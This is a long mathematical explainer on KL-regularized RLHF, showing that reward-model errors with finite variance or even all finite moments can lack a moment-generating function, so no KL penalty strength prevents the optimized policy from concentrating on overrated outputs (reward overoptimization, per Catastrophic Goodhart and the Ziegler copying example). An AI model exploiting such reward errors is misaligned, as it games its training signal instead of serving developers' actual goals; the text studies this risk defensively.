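# Reward errors with finite moments but no moment-generating function: why finite variance does not protect KL-regularized optimization

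## What does KL-regularized optimization do to errors in the reward?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adapts a language model to human preferences. People compare sample outputs of the model, and a second model, the reward model, learns from their choices to give any output a numerical score. The language model then trains to produce outputs with high scores. The reward model only approximates what people want, so its scores contain errors, and training the language model hard enough on the scores also trains it on the errors. To limit this, developers usually subtract from the reward a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained model has moved from the original model.

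KL regularization protects against some reward errors but fails at every strength against others, depending on how fast the probability of a very large error falls as the error grows. Variance, a common measure of noise, is a poor guide to this rate.

### Proxy reward, true utility and error

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), the source of most later descriptions of the RLHF pipeline, contains a good example of a reward error. A model trained to summarize using 60,000 human labels mostly copied whole sentences from its source (71% of the time for Reddit posts, 98% for news articles). Labelers still preferred its summaries to the human-written reference summaries in 96% of comparisons for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the labelers were not judging the quality the researchers had in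 mind. Some labelers probably checked for copying because it is a fast way to check accuracy. Copied sentences therefore earned a high reward even though they were not what the researchers wanted from a summary.

Training maximizes a proxy reward U = V + X, where V is the output's true utility, meaning how good it really is, and X is the error. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) split the reward this way in *Catastrophic Goodhart* and attribute the error to insufficient data and human biases, among other things.

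The error X has a probability distribution because the outputs are random, even though the reward model gives the same output the same score every time. A policy is a rule that gives every possible output a probability, and the base policy is the model before reward optimization. For a fixed prompt, the mean, variance and tail of the error describe how X varies across outputs drawn from the base policy.

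### The penalty

Let p(y) be the probability of output y under the base policy and q(y) its probability under the new policy. Training looks for the q that maximizes

E[U] − β·KL(q‖p),

where the average E[U] runs over outputs of q, and β, the penalty strength, is a positive number that the developers choose. The KL divergence is

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) log( q(y) / p(y) ),

the average, under the new policy, of the log ratio of new to old probability. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. It equals zero when the two policies are identical and is positive otherwise. If q gives any probability to an output that the base policy never produces, it is infinite.

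The KL penalty for favoring a rare but possible output grows only logarithmically with its rarity. Suppose an output has a one-in-a-million chance under the base policy, and the new policy always produces it. The KL divergence is then log(1,000,000), or about 13.8 nats. If the output were a million times rarer under the base policy, the divergence would only double. The reward term, however, grows in direct proportion to U, and most of the results below follow from this difference.

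Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for the penalty. It keeps some variety in the outputs, stops the policy from moving too far from the range where the reward is valid, and, in their style tasks, also kept the text coherent and on topic. The second reason is the relevant one here. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) repeat it in *Direct Preference Optimization*, where they state that the penalty keeps the model near the distribution on which the reward model is accurate.

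Developers do not always fix β in advance. For some runs Ziegler and colleagues adjusted it during training, by at most 2% per update, to hold the KL divergence near a target (6 nats for descriptive writing, 10 for positive sentiment). Others put a hard cap on the divergence and drop the penalty term. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, treat the capped version, and its solution has the same form as the penalized one, with a multiplier in the place of β. (They write λ for that multiplier. Below, λ stands for 1/β.)

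### The solution is an exponential reweighting

The best q has an explicit formula, and it takes only a few lines to derive. Put both terms of the objective under one sum:

Σ q(y) U(y) − β Σ q(y) log( q(y) / p(y) ) = −β Σ q(y) log( q(y) / ( p(y) exp(U(y)/β) ) ).

The right-hand side looks like a KL divergence from q to the function p(y) exp(U(y)/β), except that this function need not sum to 1. Call its sum Z and divide by it:

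Z = Σ p(y) exp(U(y)/β) = E[exp(U/β)], with the average now over the base policy,

t(y) = p(y) exp(U(y)/β) / Z.

Now t is a proper probability distribution, and the objective becomes

β log Z − β·KL(q‖t).

The first term does not depend on q. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when q = t. So t is the unique best policy, and the best achievable value is β log Z.

*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives the proof in this compact form. *Learning When to Think* (2026) derives the same formula by calculus, with a Lagrange multiplier for the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1. The result is much older than language models. Physicists know t as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and Dymetman (2026) remarks in *Exponential families from a single KL identity* that the fine-tuning literature largely rediscovered it. Multiplying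 each base probability by exp(λU) and renormalizing is called exponential tilting, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) describes KL-regularized training as tilting the base policy by the reward. The tilt is λ = 1/β, so a weak penalty means a large tilt.

A small example with three possible outputs and β = 1 shows how tilting affects an error. Output A is common and worthless, and B is less common and good. C is rare and as worthless as A, but the reward model overrates it by 5.

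| Output | Base probability | V | X | U | Base probability × exp(U) | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.900 | 0.342 |
| B | 0.09 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.245 | 0.093 |
| C | 0.01 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 1.484 | 0.565 |

The weights in the sixth column sum to Z = 2.629, and dividing by that sum gives the last column. Average proxy reward rises from 0.14 to 2.92 with a KL penalty of 1.95 nats, so the objective is 0.97, the logarithm of 2.629. Staying at the base policy would score 0.14, and always producing C would score 5 − 4.61 = 0.39, so the penalty does keep the policy from always producing C. But true utility rises only from 0.090 to 0.093, because the policy now produces C more than half the time and C has zero true utility.

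A stronger penalty does better here. With β = 5, the probability of C rises only to 0.026, while the probability of B and true utility both rise to 0.106. With β = 0.1, C gets nearly all the probability, and true utility falls almost to zero, below its starting value. People who rely on the penalty expect a suitable β to limit the effect of reward errors, as it does in this example.

The weak setting is not a far-fetched one. Ziegler and colleagues used β = 0.1 for news summaries and 0.03 for Reddit summaries, after rescaling the reward to mean 0 and variance 1 over outputs of the base policy. At β = 0.1, tilting multiplies the probability of an output five standard deviations above the mean by exp(50), about 5 × 10²¹, before normalization. (The rescaling fixes the variance. It changes the units of the tail and leaves its shape alone.)

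Training can get close to the tilted policy. In one experiment, Ziegler and colleagues used a reward they knew exactly, the log odds that a classifier gave to a text being a positive review. They could therefore estimate t directly by drawing many continuations from the base policy and reweighting each by exp(U/β). After 2 million training episodes, the trained policies fell well short of this optimum, but longer training largely closed the gap. The estimate was impractical at larger KL divergences, as one would expect, because at a large tilt most of the weight is on outputs too rare to appear in a sample.

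### The normalizer has to be finite

The derivation divides by Z, which makes sense only if Z is finite. Z is finite when there are three outputs, but if there are infinitely many and their rewards have no upper limit, the sum that defines Z can diverge, and then t does not exist.

Dymetman states that the formula holds if E[exp(U/β)] is finite, which is automatic when there are finitely many outputs or the reward is bounded above. Rafailov and colleagues give a full derivation without stating this condition. It is easy to overlook in their setting because their training method compares pairs of outputs, so the normalizer Z cancels and never has to be computed. A language model with a length limit has finitely many outputs, so its Z is always finite, though possibly enormous. An infinite Z is therefore an idealization, as is an unbounded reward.

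The moment-generating function (MGF) of a random variable X maps λ to E[exp(λX)]. The normalizer Z is thus the MGF of the proxy reward at λ = 1/β. For a given penalty strength β, a best policy of the tilted form exists only if this MGF is finite at 1/β.

To see what decides this, one needs the tail function of X, written F̄(x), which is simply the probability that X exceeds x. For positive λ, the MGF is an integral of it over all x:

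E[exp(λX)] = ∫ λ exp(λx) F̄(x) dx.

As x grows, exp(λx) grows exponentially and F̄(x) shrinks. The integral is finite only if F̄(x) shrinks fast enough to offset that growth.

When the errors are normal, the KL-regularized objective always has an optimum. If the proxy reward is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, its MGF is exp(λ²/2), which is finite for every λ, and tilting moves the mean from 0 to λ. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy has an average reward of 10 and a KL divergence from the base policy of 50 nats, which is large but finite.

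With exponential errors, the regularized objective has an optimum only if the KL penalty is large enough. If F̄(x) = exp(−x) for positive x, the MGF is 1/(1 − λ) for λ < 1 and infinite for λ ≥ 1. An optimum then exists only when β > 1, so a developer could fix the problem by increasing β.

Both examples treat the reward as if it were all error. When the reward also includes true utility, the normalizer involves U, so an infinite MGF for X causes trouble only if the MGF of U is infinite too. Usually it is. If X and V are independent, E[exp(λU)] is the product of E[exp(λX)] and E[exp(λV)], and the second factor is never zero, so the product is infinite whenever the first factor is. The same holds without independence if V has a lower bound, because U is then at least X plus a fixed (possibly negative) constant. The exception is when V falls without limit on exactly the outputs where X is huge,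 so that the two cancel. Kwa and colleagues note that this is possible, but call it unusual and do not expect it in practice.

### Finite moments, infinite normalizer

The nth moment of X is E[Xⁿ], the average of its nth power. The first moment is the mean. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and it is finite exactly when the second moment is. Higher moments give more weight to extreme values, but an error can have finite moments of every order and still have no moment-generating function. The function gets its name because, where it exists around zero, its derivatives at zero are the moments.

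Kwa and colleagues raised the question of tails in RLHF by asking whether controlling the KL divergence can secure good outcomes when the reward contains errors. They found that the answer depends on the tail of the error. When the MGF is infinite at every positive λ, there are policies with arbitrarily high proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence. Zhang and colleagues have since studied the problem in learning theory, where standard KL arguments also rely on an MGF that may not exist.

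Kwa and colleagues illustrate their result by plotting a Student t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a bell-shaped curve whose tail falls off like a power of x. Its variance is finite, but its fourth moment is infinite. Errors whose moments are all finite can be dangerous too, although a reader could easily conclude from this plot that only errors with an infinite moment are.

Finite moments do not guarantee a finite moment-generating function. A lognormal error X = exp(N), where N is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, has a mean of about 1.65 and a variance of about 4.67, and all its higher moments are finite too. Yet E[exp(λX)] is infinite for every λ above 0. Increasing the penalty β made this expectation finite for exponential errors, but it cannot do so here, because every β, however large, corresponds to some positive λ.

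## How can every moment be finite when the moment-generating function is not?

The moment-generating function combines all the moments in one infinite sum, and infinitely many finite numbers can add up to infinity. Suppose first that the error X is never negative. The exponential function has the power series

exp(λX) = 1 + λX + λ²X²/2! + λ³X³/3! + …,

and averaging both sides gives

E[exp(λX)] = Σ λⁿ E[Xⁿ] / n!, with n running from 0 upward.

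For positive λ no term is negative, so the order of averaging and summing does not matter, and the equation holds even when both sides are infinite. Finite moments make each term finite, but whether the sum is finite depends on how fast the moments grow compared with n!. For the exponential errors mentioned earlier, E[Xⁿ] is n!, so the terms are λⁿ, and they add up to 1/(1 − λ) when λ is below 1. If E[Xⁿ]/n! grows faster than Cⁿ for every constant C, the series diverges for every positive λ.

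Real errors also take negative values, but these cannot make the average of exp(λX) infinite when λ is positive. If X is negative, exp(λX) lies between 0 and 1, so negative errors add at most 1 to the average.

### The moments of a lognormal error

Let X = exp(N), where N is normal with mean μ and variance σ². The nth power of X is exp(nN), so the nth moment of X is the MGF of N at the point n, and normal variables do have an MGF. Schmüdgen (2020), in *Ten Lectures on the Moment Problem*, does the calculation directly for μ = 0 and σ = 1. With y = ln x,

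E[Xⁿ] = (1/√(2π)) ∫ exp(ny − y²/2) dy.

Completing the square turns the exponent ny − y²/2 into n²/2 − (y − n)²/2. The first part is a constant. The second gives a normal density centered on n, which integrates to 1, so E[Xⁿ] = exp(n²/2). For general μ and σ the same steps give

E[Xⁿ] = exp(nμ + n²σ²/2).

Every moment is therefore finite. With μ = 0 and σ = 1, the formula gives the mean of 1.65 and the variance of 4.67 mentioned earlier, and a kurtosis of 113.9. (Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. It equals 3 for every normal distribution.)

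The exponent n²/2 grows faster than the logarithm of n!, which is roughly n ln n. When λ is small, the terms λⁿ exp(n²/2)/n! shrink at first, then grow. The table shows them for λ = 0.01, which corresponds to a very strong penalty of β = 100.

| n | Term |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.016 |
| 2 | 0.00037 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 6 | 9.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 7 | 8.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 8 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
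| 12 | 0.039 |
| 14 | 4,173 |
| 20 | 3.0 × 10²⁸ |

The terms shrink through n = 7 and then grow without limit, so the series diverges, even though the sum through n = 7, 1.01687, appears to have converged. A stronger penalty only delays this growth. At β = 1,000,000, the smallest term is at n = 17 instead of n = 7.

High kurtosis does not cause the divergence. A lognormal with σ = 0.1 instead of 1 looks almost normal and has a kurtosis of 3.16, but its MGF is still infinite for every positive λ, because n²σ²/2 outgrows n ln n for any σ above zero. An exponential error has an MGF even though its kurtosis is 9.

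### The moments of a Weibull error

A Weibull error with shape k and unit scale has the tail function F̄(x) = exp(−x^k). One can produce it from an exponential variable T by taking X = T^(1/k), since X exceeds x exactly when T exceeds x^k. Its moments are

E[Xⁿ] = E[T^(n/k)] = Γ(1 + n/k),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions: Γ(1 + m) = m! for whole numbers m.

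For k = 1/2, the error is the square of an exponential variable, so its nth moment is (2n)!. The first four moments are 2, 24, 720 and 40,320. They give a mean of 2, a variance of 24 − 4 = 20 and a kurtosis of 87.7.

The terms of the series are now λⁿ(2n)!/n!, so term n + 1 is λ(4n + 2) times term n. However small λ is, this multiplier eventually exceeds 1, and the terms then grow without limit. The growth starts at n of roughly 1/(4λ), later than for the lognormal. At λ = 0.01, the terms shrink to about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ at n = 25 and then grow. The same happens for every shape k below 1, because the factor by which Γ(1 + n/k)/n! grows from one term to the next then increases without limit.

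### The same result from the tail

We can also reach this conclusion without a series by using the tail function F̄ and the earlier formula for the MGF as the integral of λ exp(λx) F̄(x).

For a lognormal error with μ = 0, F̄(x) is close to exp(−(ln x)²/(2σ²)), apart from a factor that falls only like 1/ln x. The integrand therefore grows or shrinks with the exponent

λx − (ln x)²/(2σ²).

A squared logarithm grows more slowly than any positive multiple of x, so this exponent eventually becomes positive and keeps rising, and the integral is infinite. For a Weibull error, the exponent is λx − x^k. If k is below 1, the exponent is positive for all x above λ^(−1/(1−k)), so the MGF is infinite for every positive λ. If k is above 1, x^k eventually exceeds λx for every λ, and the MGF is always finite. If k equals 1, the MGF is finite only when λ is below 1.

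These crossing points can lie very far out. With λ = 0.01 and σ = 1, λx permanently overtakes (ln x)²/2 near x = 3,280, and the chance of a lognormal error that large is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶. For the Weibull error with k = 1/2, the crossing is at x = 10,000, and the chance of a larger error is exp(−100), or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

The moments are finite because a power of x grows much more slowly than an exponential. The nth moment is the integral of n xⁿ⁻¹ F̄(x), and xⁿ⁻¹ equals exp((n − 1) ln x). If the tail is F̄(x) = exp(−h(x)), then all moments are finite when h(x) eventually exceeds every multiple of ln x, and there is no MGF when every positive multiple of x eventually exceeds h(x). Many functions meet both conditions, including (ln x)²/(2σ²) and x^k with 0 < k < 1.

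### How fast the moments may grow

Lin (2017), in *Recent Developments on the Moment Problem*, gives an exact criterion for a nonnegative error X. The MGF is finite for some positive λ if and only if the nth root of E[Xⁿ] grows at most linearly in n. Equivalently, some constant c satisfies E[Xⁿ] ≤ cⁿ n! for every n.

To prove the equivalence, first suppose the nth root of E[Xⁿ] is at most Cn for some constant C, so that E[Xⁿ] ≤ (Cn)ⁿ. Since n! is at least (n/e)ⁿ, each term λⁿE[Xⁿ]/n! of the series is at most (λCe)ⁿ, and the series converges whenever λ is below 1/(Ce). Conversely, suppose E[exp(λX)] is a finite number M. The terms are nonnegative and sum to M, so each is at most M. Then E[Xⁿ] ≤ M n!/λⁿ, and the nth root of the right-hand side grows linearly in n.

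For the lognormal, the nth root of the nth moment is exp(μ + nσ²/2), which grows exponentially. For a Weibull error, it grows like n^(1/k), which is linear at k = 1 and quadratic at k = 1/2. The criterion concerns only the growth rate as n goes to infinity, so no finite set of moments can violate it, including the first two, which determine the variance.

### The sub-Weibull scale

The exponent in n^(1/k) also provides a scale for comparing errors. Vladimirova, Girard and colleagues (2019), in *Sub-Weibull distributions*, call X sub-Weibull with tail parameter θ if the probability that |X| is at least x never exceeds a·exp(−b·x^(1/θ)), for some positive constants a and b. They prove that this is equivalent to either of two other conditions:

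- the nth root of E[|X|ⁿ] is at most a constant times n^θ;
- |X|^(1/θ) has an MGF.

An error that meets the definition for one θ also meets it for every larger θ, so the smallest such θ is the informative one. For a Weibull error, it is 1/k. Errors that meet the definition with θ = 1/2 are sub-Gaussian, meaning their tails are no heavier than a normal tail. Those that meet it with θ = 1 are called "sub-exponential" in high-dimensional statistics. They are light-tailed, even though probability theory uses the name "subexponential" for a class of heavy-tailed distributions.

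The table shows where several positive errors fall on this scale. The power law's tail, F̄(x) = x⁻³ for x above 1, falls at the same rate as the tail of the t-distribution in Kwa and colleagues' plot.

| Error | nth moment | nth root at n = 10 | nth root at n = 20 | Smallest θ | MGF finite for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull, k = 2 | Γ(1 + n/2) | 1.6 | 2.1 | 1/2 | every λ |
| Exponential (k = 1) | n! | 4.5 | 8.3 | 1 | λ < 1 |
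| Weibull, k = 1/2 | (2n)! | 69 | 249 | 2 | no positive λ |
| Lognormal, σ = 1 | exp(n²/2) | 148 | 22,026 | none | no positive λ |
| Power law | 3/(3 − n) for n < 3, then infinite | infinite | infinite | none | no positive λ |

The parameter θ measures how strongly one has to compress an error before it has an MGF. The Weibull error with k = 1/2 has no MGF, but its square root does, because the square root is an exponential variable. No positive power of a lognormal error has an MGF, because every such power is also lognormal. The lognormal's tail is therefore too heavy for any value of θ, even though all its moments are finite.

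Shifting or rescaling an error leaves θ unchanged, as Vladimirova and colleagues point out, so standardizing a reward cannot give it an MGF.

Multiplication does change θ. The product of two sub-Weibull variables with parameters θ₁ and θ₂ is sub-Weibull with parameter θ₁ + θ₂, so light-tailed factors can have a heavy-tailed product. The cube of a normal variable, for example, has θ = 3/2 and no MGF. Vladimirova and colleagues found the same effect in neural networks with independent normal weights, where the values computed in layer ℓ have tail parameter ℓ/2. That exceeds 1 from the third layer on. (The randomness there comes from drawing the weights afresh. A reward model has fixed weights and its errors vary across outputs, so the result does not carry over to it directly.)

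*Exponential tilting of subweibull distributions* (Townes, 2024) connects the scale with exponential tilting, the reweighting that KL-regularized training performs. When θ (1/q in the paper's notation) is below 1, every tilt is possible and none changes θ. A positive error without an MGF, such as a Weibull error with θ above 1, allows only negative tilts, which favor low values, but reward maximization needs a positive tilt. At the borderline θ = 1, exponential errors allow tilts only up to a limit, while Poisson errors allow all of them.

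### Different distributions with the same moments

If an error's MGF is finite on both sides of zero, its moments determine its distribution. Otherwise, two different distributions can have all the same moments. C. C. Heyde proved in 1963 that this happens with the lognormal. Stieltjes had found such examples in 1894, and Schmüdgen credits him with the lognormal case as well.

Let f be the lognormal density with μ = 0 and σ = 1, and take

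f_ε(x) = f(x)·[1 + ε sin(2π ln x)], with ε between −1 and 1.

The bracket is never negative. To see that the sine term changes no moment, substitute y = ln x and complete the square as before. With t = y − n, the change in the nth moment is

ε·exp(n²/2)·(1/√(2π)) ∫ exp(−t²/2) sin(2πt + 2πn) dt.

Because n is a whole number, sin(2πt + 2πn) equals sin(2πt). This is odd in t and exp(−t²/2) is even, so the integral is zero. Setting n = 0 shows that the total probability is still 1.

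At ε = 1, the density in this family is zero wherever ln x is 3/4 above an integer, and twice the lognormal density wherever ln x is 1/4 above one. About 32% of the probability has moved compared with the lognormal, yet the mean, variance, kurtosis and all other moments are the same. Lin notes that a distribution of this kind also shares its moments with infinitely many discrete distributions. For the lognormal, one of these takes only the values exp(m) for integers m, with probabilities proportional to exp(−m²/2).

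*Notes on Transversality and Statistical Degeneracies in Distributional Models* (2026) explains that the method of moments, which fits a distribution by matching its moments to those of the data, may therefore converge to the wrong distribution. The risk depends on which distributions the statistician allows as candidates. If only lognormals are allowed, the mean and variance are enough to identify μ and σ.

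A distribution without an MGF can still be determined by its moments. For positive errors with density proportional to exp(−x^k), Schmüdgen shows that the moments determine the distribution exactly when k is at least 1/2. The moments also determine the distribution of a Weibull error X with k = 1/2, because √X has an MGF, a sufficient condition that Hardy published in 1917 and 1918. They do not determine the Weibull distribution with k = 1/3, which is the distribution of the cube of an exponential variable. *Moment Determinacy of Powers and Products of Nonnegative Random Variables* (2014) derives this from the rapid growth of the moments. For errors symmetric around zero, with density proportional to exp(−|x|^k), the moments fail to determine the distribution for every k below 1, the same values for which the MGF does not exist.

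Every distribution in Heyde's family has an infinite MGF at every positive λ, just like the lognormal, because the power series for E[exp(λX)] depends only on the moments. The full list of moments therefore determines whether a positive error has an MGF, even when it does not determine the distribution, so the ambiguity in Heyde's example is harmless for KL-regularized training in this respect. Finitely many moments are not enough. By the Richter–Tchakaloff theorem, which Schmüdgen covers in his lectures, some distribution on finitely many points has the same first hundred moments as the lognormal, and its MGF is finite for every λ.

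## What do heavy-tailed, long-tailed and subexponential mean?

Probability theorists call an error heavy-tailed when its MGF is infinite for every positive λ. These are the errors that no KL penalty strength protects against. Proofs about them often use two smaller classes, the long-tailed and the subexponential errors. Foss, Korshunov and Zachary (2013) define all three in *An Introduction to Heavy-Tailed and Subexponential Distributions* and remark that practically every heavy-tailed distribution used in applications is also long-tailed and subexponential. The exceptions are artificial, but they show which property each proof needs.

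As before, we write the tail as F̄(x) = exp(−h(x)). The function h never decreases, and a steeper h means a lighter tail. Its derivative h′(x), where it exists, is the hazard rate, which equals the density at x divided by F̄(x). This is the chance, per unit of x, that an error lies just above x given that it exceeds x. Exponential errors with mean 1 have h(x) = x and a hazard rate of 1 everywhere.

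### Heavy-tailed errors

An error X is heavy-tailed if E[exp(λX)] is infinite for every λ > 0, and light-tailed otherwise. Equivalently, X is heavy-tailed if no decaying exponential bounds its tail F̄(x) = P(X > x), meaning that exp(λx)F̄(x) is unbounded as x grows for every λ > 0.

To see the equivalence, suppose E[exp(λX)] = M < ∞ for some λ > 0. Whenever X exceeds x, exp(λX) exceeds exp(λx), so exp(λx)F̄(x) ≤ M, which gives the exponential bound F̄(x) ≤ M·exp(−λx). Conversely, if F̄(x) ≤ C·exp(−λ₀x) for some positive constants C and λ₀, then the integral of λ exp(λx)F̄(x) is finite for every positive λ below λ₀, and so is E[exp(λX)].

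An error is heavy-tailed when h(x)/x comes arbitrarily close to 0 at arbitrarily large x, though the ratio need not stay close to 0 in between.

A sum of positive terms is heavy-tailed exactly when at least one term is, even if the terms depend on each other (Foss and colleagues set this as an exercise). For two terms A and B, the sum is at least A, so it is heavy-tailed if A is. If both are light-tailed, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds E[exp(λ(A + B))] by the square root of E[exp(2λA)]·E[exp(2λB)], which is finite for small λ. So if an error is a sum of positive components, one heavy-tailed component is enough to make the normalizer infinite.

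### Long-tailed errors

An error is long-tailed if F̄(x) is never zero and, for every fixed y above 0,

F̄(x + y)/F̄(x) → 1 as x grows.

This ratio is the probability that an error above x also exceeds x + y. For a long-tailed error and any fixed y, this probability is close to 1 when x is very large. The table gives the probability for y = 1.

| Error | x = 10 | x = 1,000 | x = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
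| Normal | 0.00003 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Exponential | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Tail exp(−x/ln x) | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Weibull, k = 1/2 | 0.86 | 0.984 | 0.9995 |
| Lognormal, σ = 1 | 0.77 | 0.993 | 0.99999 |

A long tail is also nearly flat over distances that grow slowly enough with x. According to Foss and colleagues, the distance can grow at any rate slower than x^(1−k) for a Weibull error, x/ln x for a lognormal error, and ln x for the tail exp(−x/ln x). Increasing x from 10,000 to 10,010 lowers the Weibull tail with k = 1/2 by about 5%, the lognormal tail by about 1%, and the tail exp(−x/ln x) by 62%.

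Every long-tailed error is heavy-tailed. For any positive λ, F̄(x + 1)/F̄(x) is at least exp(−λ/2) beyond some point x₀, because the ratio tends to 1. So F̄(x₀ + n) is at least F̄(x₀)exp(−λn/2) for every whole number n, while exp(λx) grows by a factor of exp(λn) from x₀ to x₀ + n. Their product therefore grows at least like exp(λn/2). Between whole steps the bound loses only a constant factor, so exp(λx)F̄(x) tends to infinity, which is more than heavy-tailedness requires.

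### Subexponential errors

A positive error is subexponential if, for two independent copies X₁ and X₂,

P(X₁ + X₂ > x)/F̄(x) → 2 as x grows.

The probability that at least one copy exceeds x is 2F̄(x) − F̄(x)², which is close to 2F̄(x) when x is large. Under the definition, therefore, a very large sum almost always contains one term that is very large by itself. Probability theorists call this the principle of a single big jump.

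For exponential errors, the ratio is 1 + x, which grows without limit because many large sums come from two moderately large terms. Foss and colleagues illustrate the difference by fixing the sum X₁ + X₂ of two Weibull errors and looking at X₁'s share of it. For a large sum, the share is usually close to 0 or 1 when k is 1/2, equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1 when k is 1, and usually close to one half when k is 2.

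Lin (2018), in *Second order subexponential distributions with finite mean and their applications*, shows how fast the ratio approaches 2. (This is not the Lin who gave the moment criterion.) For lognormal errors and for Weibull errors with k below 1, the excess over 2 is approximately 2E[X] times the probability that an error is at most x + 1, given that it exceeds x. With k = 1/2 this is about 2/√x, so the ratio is about 2.02 at x = 10,000.

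If an error can be negative, the definition applies to max(X, 0), which has the same upper tail.

Every subexponential error is long-tailed. To prove this for positive errors, fix y and write F(y) for 1 − F̄(y), the probability that X is at most y. The sum X₁ + X₂ exceeds x in each of these three cases, which do not overlap:

- X₂ exceeds x;
- X₂ is at most y, and X₁ exceeds x;
- X₂ lies between y and x, and X₁ exceeds x − y.

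Adding the three probabilities and dividing by F̄(x) gives

P(X₁ + X₂ > x)/F̄(x) ≥ 1 + F(y) + (F(x) − F(y))·F̄(x − y)/F̄(x).

If the left-hand side tends to 2, then the ratio F̄(x − y)/F̄(x) has an upper bound that tends to (1 − F(y))/(1 − F(y)) = 1. The ratio is also at least 1, so it tends to 1, and the error is long-tailed.

A heavy-tailed error comes close to satisfying the definition already. Finkelshtein and Tkachov (2018), in *Kesten's Bound for Sub-Exponential Densities on the Real Line*, recall a theorem that, for every positive heavy-tailed error, the lower limit of P(X₁ + X₂ > x)/F̄(x) is exactly 2. Such an error is thus subexponential whenever the ratio has a limit at all. (Some light-tailed errors have the same lower limit. Foss and colleagues give one that takes only the values 3ⁿ, with probabilities proportional to exp(−3ⁿ).)

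### Pitman's hazard-rate criterion

Checking the definition directly requires the distribution of a sum, which rarely has a simple formula. Pitman published a test in 1980 that needs only h and its derivative, and Chen (2025), in *Moderately Heavy Extreme Values under Extreme Long-Range Dependence*, states it as follows. Suppose that beyond some x₀ the hazard rate h′ exists and decreases to 0. If

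∫ exp(x h′(x) − h(x)) h′(x) dx, taken from x₀ to infinity,

is finite, then the error is subexponential.

The reason is easiest to see for positive errors. If X₁ + X₂ exceeds x, then either one of the two is at most x/2 or both are above x/2. With f for the density, this gives

P(X₁ + X₂ > x)/F̄(x) = 2 ∫ [F̄(x − t)/F̄(x)] f(t) dt + F̄(x/2)²/F̄(x),

where t runs from 0 to x/2. A hazard rate that tends to 0 makes the error long-tailed, so the bracket tends to 1 for each fixed t. A decreasing hazard rate also gives h(x) − h(x − t) ≤ t h′(t) for t up to x/2. The whole integrand is then at most exp(t h′(t) − h(t)) h′(t), which is Pitman's integrand. Since that has a finite integral, the dominated convergence theorem lets us take the limit inside, and the first term tends to 2. By the same inequality, the last term is at most exp(z h′(z) − h(z)) with z = x/2. This tends to 0, because otherwise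 Pitman's integral would be infinite.

For a Weibull error with k below 1, h(x) = x^k and h′(x) = k x^(k−1), which decreases to 0. The exponent x h′(x) − h(x) is −(1 − k)x^k. Substituting u = x^k turns the integral, taken from 0, into

∫ exp(−(1 − k)u) du = 1/(1 − k).

The integral is finite, so the error is subexponential. It grows without limit as k approaches 1. At k = 1 the test does not apply, because the hazard rate of an exponential error stays at 1.

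For a lognormal error with μ = 0, F̄(x) is asymptotically a constant times exp(−(ln x)²/(2σ²))/ln x. The constant can be dropped because, as Chen notes, a tail that is asymptotically a constant multiple of a subexponential tail is itself subexponential. That leaves

h(x) = (ln x)²/(2σ²) + ln ln x,

h′(x) = (1/x)·(ln x/σ² + 1/ln x),

and h′ decreases to 0 once x is large enough. With u = ln x, the exponent x h′(x) − h(x) becomes

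u/σ² + 1/u − u²/(2σ²) − ln u,

and h′(x) dx becomes (u/σ² + 1/u) du. The term −u²/(2σ²) dominates, so the integral converges much as the integral of a normal density does. A nonzero μ only rescales the error, which does not change its class. Chen applies the criterion to a wider family that includes the tails exp(−(ln x)^γ) for every γ above 1.

The tail exp(−x/ln x) is much closer to exponential. Here h(x) = x/ln x, and the hazard rate is

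h′(x) = 1/ln x − 1/(ln x)²,

which decreases to 0 for x above e². The exponent simplifies to x h′(x) − h(x) = −x/(ln x)². Since x/(ln x)² eventually exceeds any multiple of ln x, the integrand falls faster than any power of x, and the integral is finite. This error is subexponential too, although its hazard rate is still 0.07 at x = 1,000,000.

### Errors that separate the classes

An error whose distribution is a lognormal restricted to the powers of 2 is heavy-tailed but not long-tailed. Let X take the values 2^m for m = 0, 1, 2, …, with probabilities proportional to exp(−cm²) for some positive c. Its nth moment is proportional to the sum over m of exp(nm ln 2 − cm²), which is finite for every n because m² outgrows m. The corresponding terms for E[exp(λX)] are exp(λ2^m − cm²), which grow without limit for every positive λ.

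The tail of this error is flat between powers of 2 and drops sharply at each one. An error above 2^m − 1 is at least 2^m, and the chance that it exceeds 2^m is about exp(−c(2m + 1)). This chance tends to 0 as m grows, whereas for a long-tailed error it would tend to 1. With c = 0.24, which matches a lognormal with σ = 1, an error above 1,023 has only a 0.6% chance of exceeding 1,024. For the lognormal itself, the chance is over 99%.

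Foss and colleagues use a similar staircase that drops by a factor of 4 at each power of 2, but it follows a power law and has infinite variance. The lognormal staircase shows that a heavy-tailed error can fail to be long-tailed even when all its moments are finite.

The discrete distribution on the values exp(m) described earlier also has a tail that falls in steps, so it is not long-tailed. It has the same moments as a lognormal, which is long-tailed, so the moments of an error do not determine whether the error is long-tailed.

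Some long-tailed errors are not subexponential, though Kwa and colleagues note that constructing an example takes some work. One example joins exponential pieces with hazard rates 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. A piece that starts where the cumulative hazard h equals H continues until h reaches 2H + exp(H). The first four pieces end at x = 1, 8.4, 359 and about 2 × 10⁵³.

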